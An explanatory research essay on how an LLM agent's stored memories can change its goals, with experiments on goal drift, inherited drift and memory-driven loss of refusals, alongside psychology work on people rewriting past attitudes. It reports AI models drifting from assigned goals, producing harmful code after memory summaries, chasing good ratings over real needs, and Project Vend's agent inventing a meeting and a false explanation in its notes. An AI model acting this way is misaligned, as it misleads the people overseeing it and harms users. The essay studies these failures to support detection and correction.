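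The developer could also replace the model's summaries with a fixed counting rule that links each lesson to the events behind it. The store would then contain something like "chose the cheapest offer in 1 of 14 orders", with a link to the order and its deadline, instead of "prefers the cheapest offer". That would prevent the assistant's original mistake, but the assistant could still give the lesson too much weight when it next chose a supplier.

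## Does a changed memory change what an AI agent pursues?

If the purchasing assistant relies too heavily on one lesson, it may start buying from different suppliers. It is less clear whether the assistant would then be pursuing something different, because its weights are the same and only the text it reads has changed.

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that changing the text in an agent's memory can be enough to change what the agent pursues. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and alignment is the match between an AI's goals and those people want it to have.) Several groups have since run experiments that bear on this argument.

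### Beliefs that redirect a goal

Herd begins with people, whose beliefs about the world determine how they pursue their goals. Most new beliefs only help them pursue those goals better, but a few change what they treat as important. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude during its work that some animals or AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion in memory. It would then apply the same training to many more beings.

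Developers want agents to learn useful things without learning anything that changes the agents' goals, but Herd doubts that they can separate the two neatly. An agent might work out which folder the reports belong in and also that AI agents are a type of person, and it would save both conclusions in the same way. He doesn't expect developers to give up on memory, because an agent that can't learn on the job is of limited use.

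Herd also suggests that some values may settle. An agent that reflects on its values and stores its conclusions might gradually remove the contradictions among them, until further reflection changed nothing. He calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could make an agent either safer or more dangerous. The result might be predictable from the agent's starting point, or it might depend on which conclusions the agent reached first. This part of the argument is conjecture, and it would be hard to confirm from an agent's notes alone, because some of the chains of rewritten text described earlier also stopped changing without any reflection on values.

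Herd's examples don't clearly involve a change of values in the sense used here. The child may have cared about animals all along and only now learned what that required. Similarly, the shop owner who wrongly believed that the dairy had cheated her would stop buying from it because she still cared about fairness. Herd says in a footnote that he uses "goals" and "values" interchangeably, and his claim is about how an agent's goals work out in practice. The distinction still matters to a manager whose assistant has stopped buying from small suppliers. The manager can use evidence to correct a false belief about those suppliers, but that won't help if the assistant has stopped giving fairness much weight.

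Most commenters on the essay agreed with it. The commenter plex disagreed most sharply and was more pessimistic than Herd. Plex thought that this kind of learning would make most current alignment work fail in future systems, and that together with a tendency to seek power it looked like "the core mechanism of doom". Herd replied that a learning agent is still built around a language model, so work on aligning that model remains useful but probably isn't enough. He agreed that power-seeking is a real danger, but not that it is inevitable. If developers attended to an agent's goals before those goals became fixed, the problem might be fairly easy or close to impossible, and he didn't think we could learn which from abstract arguments.

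Another commenter, StanislavKrym, imagined that an AI trained to obey orders might work out that its widespread use is bad for humanity and then refuse to cooperate. Herd accepted this as one of many possible outcomes for such an agent, and said that predicting which one will occur is very hard.

The argument may be limited if an agent's memory works by retrieving pieces of old conversations, as the writer Gwern Branwen thought ChatGPT's did. He thought so because users found that it recalled something from another session either fully or not at all. In such an agent, a belief that redirects its goals in one session will have no effect in the next unless the system retrieves it. Branwen was discussing how useful ChatGPT's memory was, not its effect on goals.

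Training may also outweigh whatever the agent has written down. In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam points out that text instructions don't usually override a model's safety training. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a changed memory can affect what the agent pursues.

### Following, imitating and changing priorities

If an agent's weights stay fixed, a developer could make it behave as it did on its first day, apart from chance variation, by emptying the memory store and restoring the original files. A change in the agent's priorities therefore can't be hidden in the model, although it can be spread across many entries in the store.

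Stored text can change an agent's conduct in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

| Effect | How it would look in the purchasing assistant | What should undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following stored text | It reads "prefers the cheapest offer" and buys the cheapest part | Deleting or correcting that sentence |
| Imitating past conduct | It reads a log of cheap orders, with no stated preference, and places another | Removing those orders from what it reads |
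| Lasting change of priorities | It puts low cost first in many kinds of decision, including some that the original note doesn't cover | No single deletion, because other entries now support the same choices |

These effects can occur together, and one can lead to another. If the assistant follows a mistaken note for a month, its log will fill with examples of that conduct, which it could later imitate. Most of the experiments weren't designed to tell the effects apart, but their details often help.

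### Restoring a self-description

Tallam's first experiment tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its original behaviour. The original description contained instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited version replaced these with instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited version was in place, the agent dealt with a series of users and decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

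The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, gave advice on five awkward problems at work, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's software. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows the average scores.

| Self-description and memory | Decisive, low-caveat style | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
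| Original, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the original description was back in place. *Layered Mutability* expresses this as a ratio:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

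The same calculation for thoroughness gives about 0.94, so almost none of the lost thoroughness came back. The restored agent also matched its self-description poorly, scoring 3.6 compared with 7.0 before.

The users' repeated requests for speed during the memory phase may explain this result. One user asked the agent to remember that the team valued a quick first answer over a complete one. The restored agent therefore had instructions to be careful in its self-description and memories of a team that wanted speed, and its answers fell somewhere between the two. The agent seems to have been following stored text, and a human adviser who remembered the same requests might well have done the same.

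Tallam's experiment could not show that the edit itself had left a trace, because it had no second agent that received the same requests but kept its original self-description throughout. If such an agent had also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have made no difference to the final result. With only five problems and one model, the experiment is best read as a demonstration that restoring one file doesn't cancel the effect of what is in another.

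In a later pilot, Tallam replaced the users' requests with a fixed set of 50 short questions and answers about software, written in advance and unrelated to the test problems. Two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each answered ten problems three times under the same four conditions. No model judged the answers. The main measure used an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance in the table is how far each answer was from the original agent's answer to the same problem.

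| Self-description and memory | GPT-4o mini, distance | GPT-4o mini, characters | Claude Haiku 4.5, distance | Claude Haiku 4.5, characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no memories | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited, no memories | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited, with memories | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

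After the restoration, both models' answers were about as far from the originals as they would have been with the edit still in place and no memories. The ratio of these distances averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This seems to confirm the first experiment's result.

But the restored agents read only their original self-description and the 50 questions and answers, and neither contained anything from the edit. So a trace of the edited character can't have changed their answers. Adding the same 50 items to an agent that had never been edited should have had the same effect.

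The distances are also hard to interpret. The original answers score zero only because Tallam compared them with themselves. Tallam didn't measure how far apart two fresh answers from the unedited agent would be, so some of the distance could be ordinary variation. Distance doesn't show the direction of a change either, because two answers can be equally far from the original and differ from it in opposite ways.

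The answer lengths are more informative. With their careful self-description restored, GPT-4o mini's answers were 64% shorter than at the start and Claude Haiku's were 34% shorter. The stored items were brief but contained no instruction to be brief, and Tallam suggests that the models picked up a short-answer style from them. If so, the models in the pilot were imitating stored examples.

The pilot also had no condition in which Tallam restored the description and cleared the memory. The planned larger study, with 2,700 answers, includes this condition. It also includes one with meaningless filler of the same length, which should show whether the content of the memories matters or only the amount of extra text.

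### Personal habits in professional work

Tallam's users got the quick advice they wanted at work. Dabas and colleagues tested memories that should have had no influence at all. In each of their 105 scenarios, an agent had to choose the settings of a software tool for a professional task in a field such as healthcare, finance or law. The agent's memory held five or six details of the user's private life. In some versions these details showed a habit, such as always picking the cheapest option or hating to wait, and in others they were equally specific but neutral. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to decide how thoroughly to check a large product catalogue before merging it into a live system.

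For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that mattered for performance, safety or the law. They then counted how many of these the agent changed for the worse, compared with its choices when it had no memories. The eight models changed between 5% and 12% of the settings for the worse when they had neutral memories, and between 38% and 83% when they had memories of a habit.

Those figures describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues had one model write the scenarios and revise them over four attempts to maximize drift in another model, GPT-5.2. The memories sometimes used the same words as the tool's settings, which made a mix-up more likely. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% remained in GPT-5.4. The wording therefore matters a good deal for some models, but it doesn't explain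 the whole effect.

Inside one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, memories of a habit had much the same effect as a direct order. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when they told it to be frugal, for example, with its activity when they told it to be the opposite. Memories of a frugal user shifted the activity in the same direction as the order to be frugal. When the researchers shifted the activity back, the model chose the right setting in 49 of 66 cases where it had chosen the wrong one.

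This fits the first row of the table of effects, except that the model applied the text far more widely than its content justified. The spread of these habits into seven professional fields could be an early sign of changed priorities, since a value applies across many situations. But the habits belonged to the user, and the agent may have been trying to please that user throughout, with its priorities unchanged but a mistaken idea of what the user wanted.

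Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories only partly helped. It changed 50% of the settings for the worse without this instruction and 33% with it, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in these scenarios, where private life and work were unrelated. In a harder test, the filter kept only 61% of relevant memories and let through about 10% of irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which matters for planning meals because it suggests that the user is a vegetarian.

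The memory systems that Dabas and colleagues tested often made the problem worse by dropping the personal context when they stored a preference. For example, "picks the cheapest flight for holidays" would become something like "prefers the cheapest option". The purchasing assistant's summary went wrong in the same way when it left out the deadline.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

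A log of past actions may influence an agent even if the log contains no stated preferences. Researchers have studied this mostly with long histories in the context window, where retrieved memories are also placed.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents run a simulated investment fund. The agents' goal, set in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the session), was either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other. During the simulation, the agents received e-mails and news stories that favoured the opposite goal but contained no orders to change.

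The researchers measured the share of its budget that an agent invested in the right stocks, and defined goal drift as the fall in that share under pressure. If an agent invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2. Four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully in the system prompt reduced drift in every model.

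Forceful instructions worked less well in another version, where the agents pursued profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions and then had to recognise when to switch. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it already held.

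Arike and colleagues tested why the agents drifted. When they replaced the profit phase with one meaningless word repeated to the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced only the agents' past responses with nonsense sentences, drift grew with the number of examples, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier responses. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The test also shows imitation without a new goal, since an agent that answers in nonsense isn't pursuing profit or anything else.

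Newer models drifted less under pressure alone. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, and let them see its whole history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

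A model that takes over also inherits its predecessor's portfolio, so until the new model sells the wrong stocks, some of the measured drift comes from its predecessor's purchases. In the version with a change of goal, several models invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings, so they had recognised the right goal but failed to act on it fully. The models that bought more of the wrong stocks are better evidence of inherited drift.

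In the most revealing test, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 rounds. Like Tallam, Menon and colleagues then kept the record but replaced the instructions. They edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched. The models that didn't switch may not have noticed the new instruction, or may have given more weight to their own conduct over the 15 rounds.

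Menon and colleagues also checked which goal the models followed when the system prompt and a user's message contradicted each other. Qwen3-235B kept to the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT models, yet it was among the most likely to copy past conduct. The Gemini models followed the user's message in this test but reliably switched goals when their system prompt changed. A developer who has checked that an agent obeys the right instructions therefore can't assume that it won't copy its past conduct instead.

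The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers think the simpler task made recovery easier, but note that the models' own preferences about who to treat first may have affected the results.

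### Repeating what seemed to work

Agents also imitate records that a memory system retrieves for them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this experience-following. When a new task closely resembles one in memory, the agent's response tends to resemble the stored response.

This is unsurprising, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Cases where the stored answers were wrong provide better evidence. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Xiong and colleagues tested three agents with different rules for what to remember. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. All three began with a small set of examples.

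| Rule for adding memories | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model judges to be good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what is actually correct | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right. Adding everything made the first two agents worse than adding nothing, even though it gave them about 2,000 more examples, probably because they copied their own mistakes and then stored the copies. Adding only correct answers helped all three, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew the answers.

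A purchasing decision often has no single correct answer. The cheapest offer for a machine part may be a good choice or an unfair one, depending on what the company cares about. A filter for correct records therefore wouldn't necessarily keep the assistant's priorities steady. The record of the rushed order would pass such a filter because the part arrived on time.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give examples of agents that learned from success in this way. They wrote 40 sets of records from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing what an agent had done and how well people had rated it. A model then read the records and handled a new request. In one case, where past patients had responded well to reassurance, Gemini 2.5 Pro told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. In another, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked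 for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose what had earned good ratings over what the customer or company needed.

The researchers wrote these records, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent would accumulate such a misleading history on its own. It is also unclear what changed in the agent. The service agent may have wanted good ratings from the start and learned that refunds produce them. That would be a new belief serving an existing goal, as in Herd's account. Or it may have copied the refunds in its records without considering the ratings.

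Another experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to showing a change of priorities, because the memories affected how the agent responded to a kind of request they weren't about. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, both with and without these summaries.

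| | Without the summaries | With the summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Requests that produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

With the summaries, the agent neither refused the remaining 25% of requests nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. Refusals fell sharply even though the weights were the same both times. Pages of advice on solving coding problems may have made a harmful request look like another coding problem. In that case, the model would still have been unwilling to help with harm but worse at recognising it. The experiment compared adding the summaries with adding no text, so a long passage of ordinary programming advice might have had a similar effect.

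### When a deleted lesson comes back

In most of these experiments, deleting the stored text or the history would probably have removed the effect. A lasting change of priorities would have to survive the deletion of the entry that started it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a mechanism that could allow this, although they studied errors and not values. In error reproduction, as they call it, an agent stores a faulty lesson, acts on it, and then draws new lessons from those actions, so the error can outlast the lesson that caused it.

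The same could happen to the purchasing assistant. Suppose it took the cheapest offer in 1 of its first 14 orders, the one with the broken machine. It then worked under the mistaken note for another 20 orders and took the cheapest offer every time. The manager finds the note and deletes it. At the next update, the system reads the log, finds the cheapest offer in 21 of 34 orders, and writes that the assistant usually buys the cheapest. The first summary misreported a single order, but this one accurately describes how the assistant now behaves.

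Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store only what the agent did and how it turned out, and to draw new guidance from those records for each task. In their tests, agents that did this succeeded more often on new tasks than agents with other memory designs, and at a lower cost. This approach should work best where the outcome exposes the error, as when a program fails to run. But the assistant's 20 cheap orders would all count as successes, because the parts arrived and the company saved money, so the new guidance could still favour the cheapest offer.

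To correct this, the manager would need to know which orders the assistant had placed because of the note. The system could log which notes the assistant had read before each order. When the manager deleted the note, the system could then leave those 20 orders out of the next summary, and the assistant's record would again show one cheap purchase in 14.

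## Would a person or an agent notice that its values had changed?

The manager in the last example could correct the purchasing assistant's record only after finding the mistaken note. The assistant had no reason to look for it, because its notes matched its log. A person whose priorities have shifted may be no better able to notice, because the obvious check is to remember what they used to care about, and that memory may have shifted too.

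### Remembering an opinion one has given up

Psychologists have mostly studied this with opinions, because they can record an opinion, change it, and then ask people what they used to think. *The Totalitarian Ego* (Greenwald, 1980) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell on students who favoured student control over the university curriculum. A week after recording that opinion, the students agreed to write an essay against it. Writing such an essay moved opinions about 10 points, on a 60-point scale, towards the essay's position. When some of the students then tried to recall their original opinion, they were wrong by about 10 points on average. Their answers roughly matched the opinion that the essay should have left them with, and most were unaware that their opinion had changed.

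*Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a similar experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman ran in 1973 on a more heated subject. They asked high-school students about several social issues, including busing, which meant taking children by bus to schools further away so that black and white pupils would learn together. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group also included a student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared strong arguments for the other side.

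The arguments changed the students' opinions. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned them that the answers would be checked. Students whom nobody had tried to persuade remembered well. The others recalled their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been, and on average, those who had originally favoured busing remembered opposing it. The warning makes it less likely that they were only trying to look consistent.

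These changes happened within a few weeks. Gregory Markus (1986) used a survey that spanned nine years. About 2,000 American parents and their grown-up children gave their political opinions in 1973. In 1982 they gave their opinions again and tried to recall their 1973 answers. The answers they recalled were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their actual 1973 answers.

Markus's result probably overstates the problem. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite earlier research in which people's answers to some political questions varied almost at random between surveys. Suppose someone's settled view is 4 on a seven-point scale, but on a whim she ticked 5 in 1973 and 3 in 1982. If in 1982 she also recalled having ticked 3 in 1973, she would seem to have rewritten her past, though she had only answered two questions in the same mood. This objection is weaker against the two experiments, because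 the researchers caused the change themselves.

In the choice-blindness experiments, a false record of an opinion changed the opinion, whereas here a changed opinion altered the memory of the record. If both happen in ordinary life, a person's memory and opinions could change together without ever appearing to conflict.

### Working back from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross explained these errors in 1989 by proposing that people recall a past attitude in two steps. They start from their present attitude, which is easy to find, and then ask whether they have any reason to think they used to be different. To answer this, they rely on an implicit theory, a set of everyday beliefs about which qualities last and what makes people change.

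A simplified formula shows what this predicts. Let $v_1$ be the past attitude, $v_2$ the present one, and $c$ the amount by which the person assumes they have changed. If they remember nothing directly, the attitude they recall is $v_2 - c$, and the error is

$$(v_2 - c) - v_1 = (v_2 - v_1) - c$$

which is the actual change minus the assumed change. Bem and McConnell's students had changed by about 10 points and presumably assumed they hadn't changed at all, so the formula gives an error of 10, about what the researchers found. Real memories would reduce the error, as would a better theory.

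The formula also predicts the opposite mistake, in which people assume a change that never happened and recall a past that is too different from the present. Michael Conway (a third Conway, unconnected to the other two's theories) and Ross found this in 1984. Students who had taken a study-skills course recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, though the course hadn't improved their grades. Students on the waiting list, who had no course to make them think they must have improved, didn't make this mistake.

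Anne Wilson and Ross reported in 2001 that students also believed they had improved as people over a period in which their self-ratings hadn't risen. Some of this may be self-flattery, since looking down on a past self is an easy way to feel good about the present one. But later experiments suggest that people's beliefs about change matter too. People were more critical of past selves that felt distant only if they believed that personal qualities can change. The same difference appeared when the researchers influenced which belief people held.

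Greenwald thinks these errors have a purpose. He compares the self to a historian who revises the past, and takes the word "totalitarian" from regimes like the one in George Orwell's *1984*, whose officials rewrite old newspapers so that the ruling party appears never to have been wrong. On his account, rewriting the past lets people take in new information and learn from their mistakes without noticing that they have changed their minds, so they feel they were right all along. This would keep their knowledge well organised but make their memory of the past less accurate.

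Most of Greenwald's evidence about rewriting concerns single opinions and facts, and he leaves open whether people rewrite more when a subject matters to them. He points out that Goethals and Reckman didn't compare busing with a less important issue, which would be the most useful comparison for values. People who care deeply about something might be more motivated to believe they always did, but they might also remember better what they said and did about it.

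### What feeling constant is worth

The shop owner might say that she has always been hard-headed about prices, or that she used to be naive about suppliers and has grown up. Either claim could be false, and Ross's theory suggests that her answer depends a good deal on whether and how she thinks running a shop changes people.

People who feel that they haven't changed will still often be right. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades, and the panel studies of values also found considerable stability. But these people may be right because constancy is common, rather than because they can detect it.

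As an invented example, suppose that 70 out of 100 people kept their priorities over ten years and 30 did not. Of the 70, 63 feel that they haven't changed. So do 18 of the 30, because they misremember their old priorities as being like their new ones. That makes 81 people who feel unchanged, of whom 63, or about 78%, are right. Without asking anyone how they felt, we would have put the chance that any one person had kept their priorities at 70%, so the feeling adds only a little evidence.

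The shop owner's invoices are better evidence because they stay the same as she changes. Prices and suppliers also change over ten years, so she would have to read the invoices carefully, but they could show that she once paid more to buy locally and then stopped.

### Words a model didn't choose

When someone asks an agent what it used to prefer, the agent can have an exact record of its own earlier words. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether language models use this advantage. Each of 15 models read two chatbot answers to the same request, chose the better one and explained why. The experimenter then cheerfully told the model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. The model's original choice and explanation were still in its context window.

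Nine models went along with the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one pilot conversation, DeepSeek-V3 called the first answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same answer for being focused and clear after the false statement, though it caught 99 of 100 such statements in that pilot. People in a version of the experiment noticed only 9% of the swaps, but the comparison isn't fair to them because the page no longer showed them both answers or which one they had picked.

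Wu then had the models give only their choice, with no explanation. Although the letter of the chosen answer was still there to check, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most of the models didn't show this rise, and six stayed nearly perfect, though the paper's abstract makes the rise sound general. For the four that did show it, having an explanation to compare with the false claim seems to have mattered more than the recorded choice.

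Noticing a change also didn't mean that a model would stick to its original choice. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly, then said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, although the experimenter gave it no reason to.

The more encouraging of these results may not apply to an agent with a rewritten memory store. The models that caught the false statement could compare it with earlier text. If the purchasing assistant's notes contain only "prefers the cheapest offer" and the system has deleted the log, no earlier text contradicts the note, so even the best of Wu's models would have no basis for rejecting it.

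Perhaps a model could notice in another way, by detecting that a statement doesn't fit its own internal processing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the internal activity that represents bread into the model's processing of the text before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes gave a reason for it.

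This suggests that the model was checking the word against its earlier internal activity, and that someone with access to that activity can fool the check. It is the closest anyone has come to producing choice blindness inside a model. In a related test, Lindsey inserted a concept and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best models succeeded only about 20% of the time. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% from a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they reworded the question slightly.

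Neither result gives much reason for optimism about long-term memory. Lindsey's check compares a word with activity from moments earlier in the same conversation. When an agent opens a note from last month, the activity that produced the note is gone, and the model can't reconstruct it unless the system also kept the text that led to the note.

### A meeting that never took place

In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs in the spring of 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It chose stock, set prices, answered customers and kept notes. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, it responded irritably and threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person,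 wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Employees told the model that it couldn't wear clothes or deliver anything because it was a language model. It tried to contact Anthropic's security staff. After working out that the date was 1 April, it recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never happened. According to the notes, security had told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The model repeated this false explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

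The false note did for this agent roughly what Greenwald thinks rewriting does for people. It blamed an embarrassing failure on a prank, so that the agent seemed to have been behaving sensibly all along. The episode doesn't show that the agent's priorities changed, and it was one incident with a model from early 2025. But it does show that an agent can return to normal behaviour and still have a wrong account of what happened, and that notes can mislead a manager even if nobody rewrites them, since this one was false when the agent first wrote it.

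### Who wrote this, and on what evidence?

A calendar or an e-mail log would have exposed the meeting at once. Detecting a change therefore requires dated records that the agent can't edit. Each entry must also show its source, so that a sentence the agent made up doesn't look like one a manager typed.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) develops such a scheme in detail. It begins with an agent that reads in an untrusted document that the user likes to share data publicly. A summarising step adds this to the user's profile, and weeks later the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." The preference was stored in the profile, but nothing in the user's own messages supported it.

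The scheme gives every entry a type. Some are observed events or reports from an identified person, others are interpretations that the system derived from those, and the rest are unverified material, such as a web page or the model's own guess. A new entry that rests on unverified material can't be recorded as an observed event or a person's report. When a better entry replaces an old one, the old one stays in the history with its dates. Before the agent says anything about itself or its user, a checker looks for supporting entries and blocks or qualifies the statement if it finds none that are current.

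He and Yu also try to stop one source from posing as several. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of original sources behind two entries, the entries count as independent only if neither set is empty and

$$R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

Ten summaries of the purchasing assistant's rushed order would all trace back to that one order, so they would count as one piece of evidence. The assistant also couldn't tell its manager "you asked me to buy the cheapest", because no message from the manager says so. The Project Vend agent couldn't have cited its meeting if the system had accepted meetings only from a trusted calendar.

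The scheme would do less well with the 20 cheap orders that the assistant placed after reading the mistaken note. They would seem to count as 20 independent sources unless the system recorded that the same note caused them all. More fundamentally, the checker governs only what the agent says about itself and its user, so an assistant could obey it perfectly and keep buying from the large distributor without mentioning it.

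Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works with a real agent. He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand, 19 with a statement that the system should block or qualify and five with a legitimate one. Their rules let none of the 19 through unqualified and allowed all five, while a simpler rule based only on source labels let through 18 of the 19. But the cases were supplied as structured data, so the program didn't have to find the claims in ordinary sentences, which is likely to be the hard part. The test also used no language model or retrieval system.

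### Does the agent know its own past?

The same two researchers propose a way to test agents in *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026). They invent two people with the same public profile, a 30-year-old software engineer from Montana called Mara. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other worked in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. An agent with the first Mara's history should deny knowing a good place for matcha by the Kamo River, even though the underlying model could easily describe one.

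An agent that has only the profile can't reliably pass. Suppose $m$ histories fit the same profile, and let $A_i$ be the answers that are right for history $i$. On a question that separates the histories, no answer is right for two of them. The agent sees the same profile and question each time, so its chances of giving each answer $a$ are the same too, and its average success is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(a \in A_i) \le \frac{1}{m}$$

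With two Maras, that is at most one half. So a short self-description file can keep an agent in character but leave it unable to say what it has done.

He and Yu plan a suite of 25 such pairs with about 10,000 questions, and have so far piloted two pairs and 22 questions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten of the questions distinguished between the two histories in a pair. On these, both models scored 0% with only a profile and between 87.5% and 100% when they had the history in some form. Failed answers nearly always fitted neither history, which could mean that the models declined to answer or that they made up a third history. A program scored the answers by keywords and patterns, and the planned check by human readers hasn't taken place.

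Two of the 22 questions resemble what Markus asked people, because they test whether the agent can distinguish an earlier belief from a later one. Claude Opus 5 got both right when the researchers had picked out the relevant evidence for it, and one right in every other set-up with a history. Two questions are far too few to support a conclusion, but a larger version could show whether agents, like people, attribute their present views to their past selves.

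In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, the physician Stefano Natangelo (2025) asks more broadly whether a system remains the same conversational partner over time. He lists five requirements: memory that keeps important facts in their context, lasting goals, self-correction, steady style and opinions, and a steady role. An agent may revise a goal or an opinion, but it has to say so, explain why, and record the revision. In one of his examples, a model states that vaccines don't cause autism, and three turns later tells a user who disagrees, "You may be right", changing its position without new evidence and without admitting the change.

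This requirement suits the present question because meeting it means making changes visible. Many people would fail it too, including Goethals and Reckman's students, who dropped their view of busing without acknowledging it. The Narrative Continuity Test can't yet be run. Natangelo says that it prescribes no protocols or thresholds, and he supports it by discussing known failures of products such as Character.AI and Replit rather than by testing a system. His claim that larger models can't meet the requirements without a different architecture is therefore still untested, and a working version of the test could help to settle it.

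### Offering the same choice again

An agent could know its past perfectly and still have changed what it cares about. To detect that change, someone has to look at its choices. A developer could give the same sample orders to a copy of the purchasing assistant every few months. The copy shouldn't be able to save anything, or the test would become part of the assistant's memory.

Suppose 40 orders have no deadline, and in each one a small supplier charges slightly more than a large one. The developer runs the orders twice, once with the assistant's notes and once with an empty memory store. The invented results below show how many orders went to the small supplier in each run.

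| | January | March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With its notes | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| With an empty memory store | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

If we treat the orders as independent, the drop in the first row is about 2.3 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten orders, the same percentage drop would be about 1.2 times the standard error, and the developer couldn't conclude much. Because the second row hasn't changed, the cause must be in the notes. If both rows had fallen by the same amount, the developer should suspect that someone had replaced or retrained the model.

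The assistant probably couldn't produce the second row by thinking about it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that had learned a user's opinions couldn't faithfully work out what they would have decided without knowing them. They did much better when they could send the question to a copy of themselves that had never seen those opinions. The experiment was about flattering users, but an agent could use the same method to find out how its notes affect its decisions.

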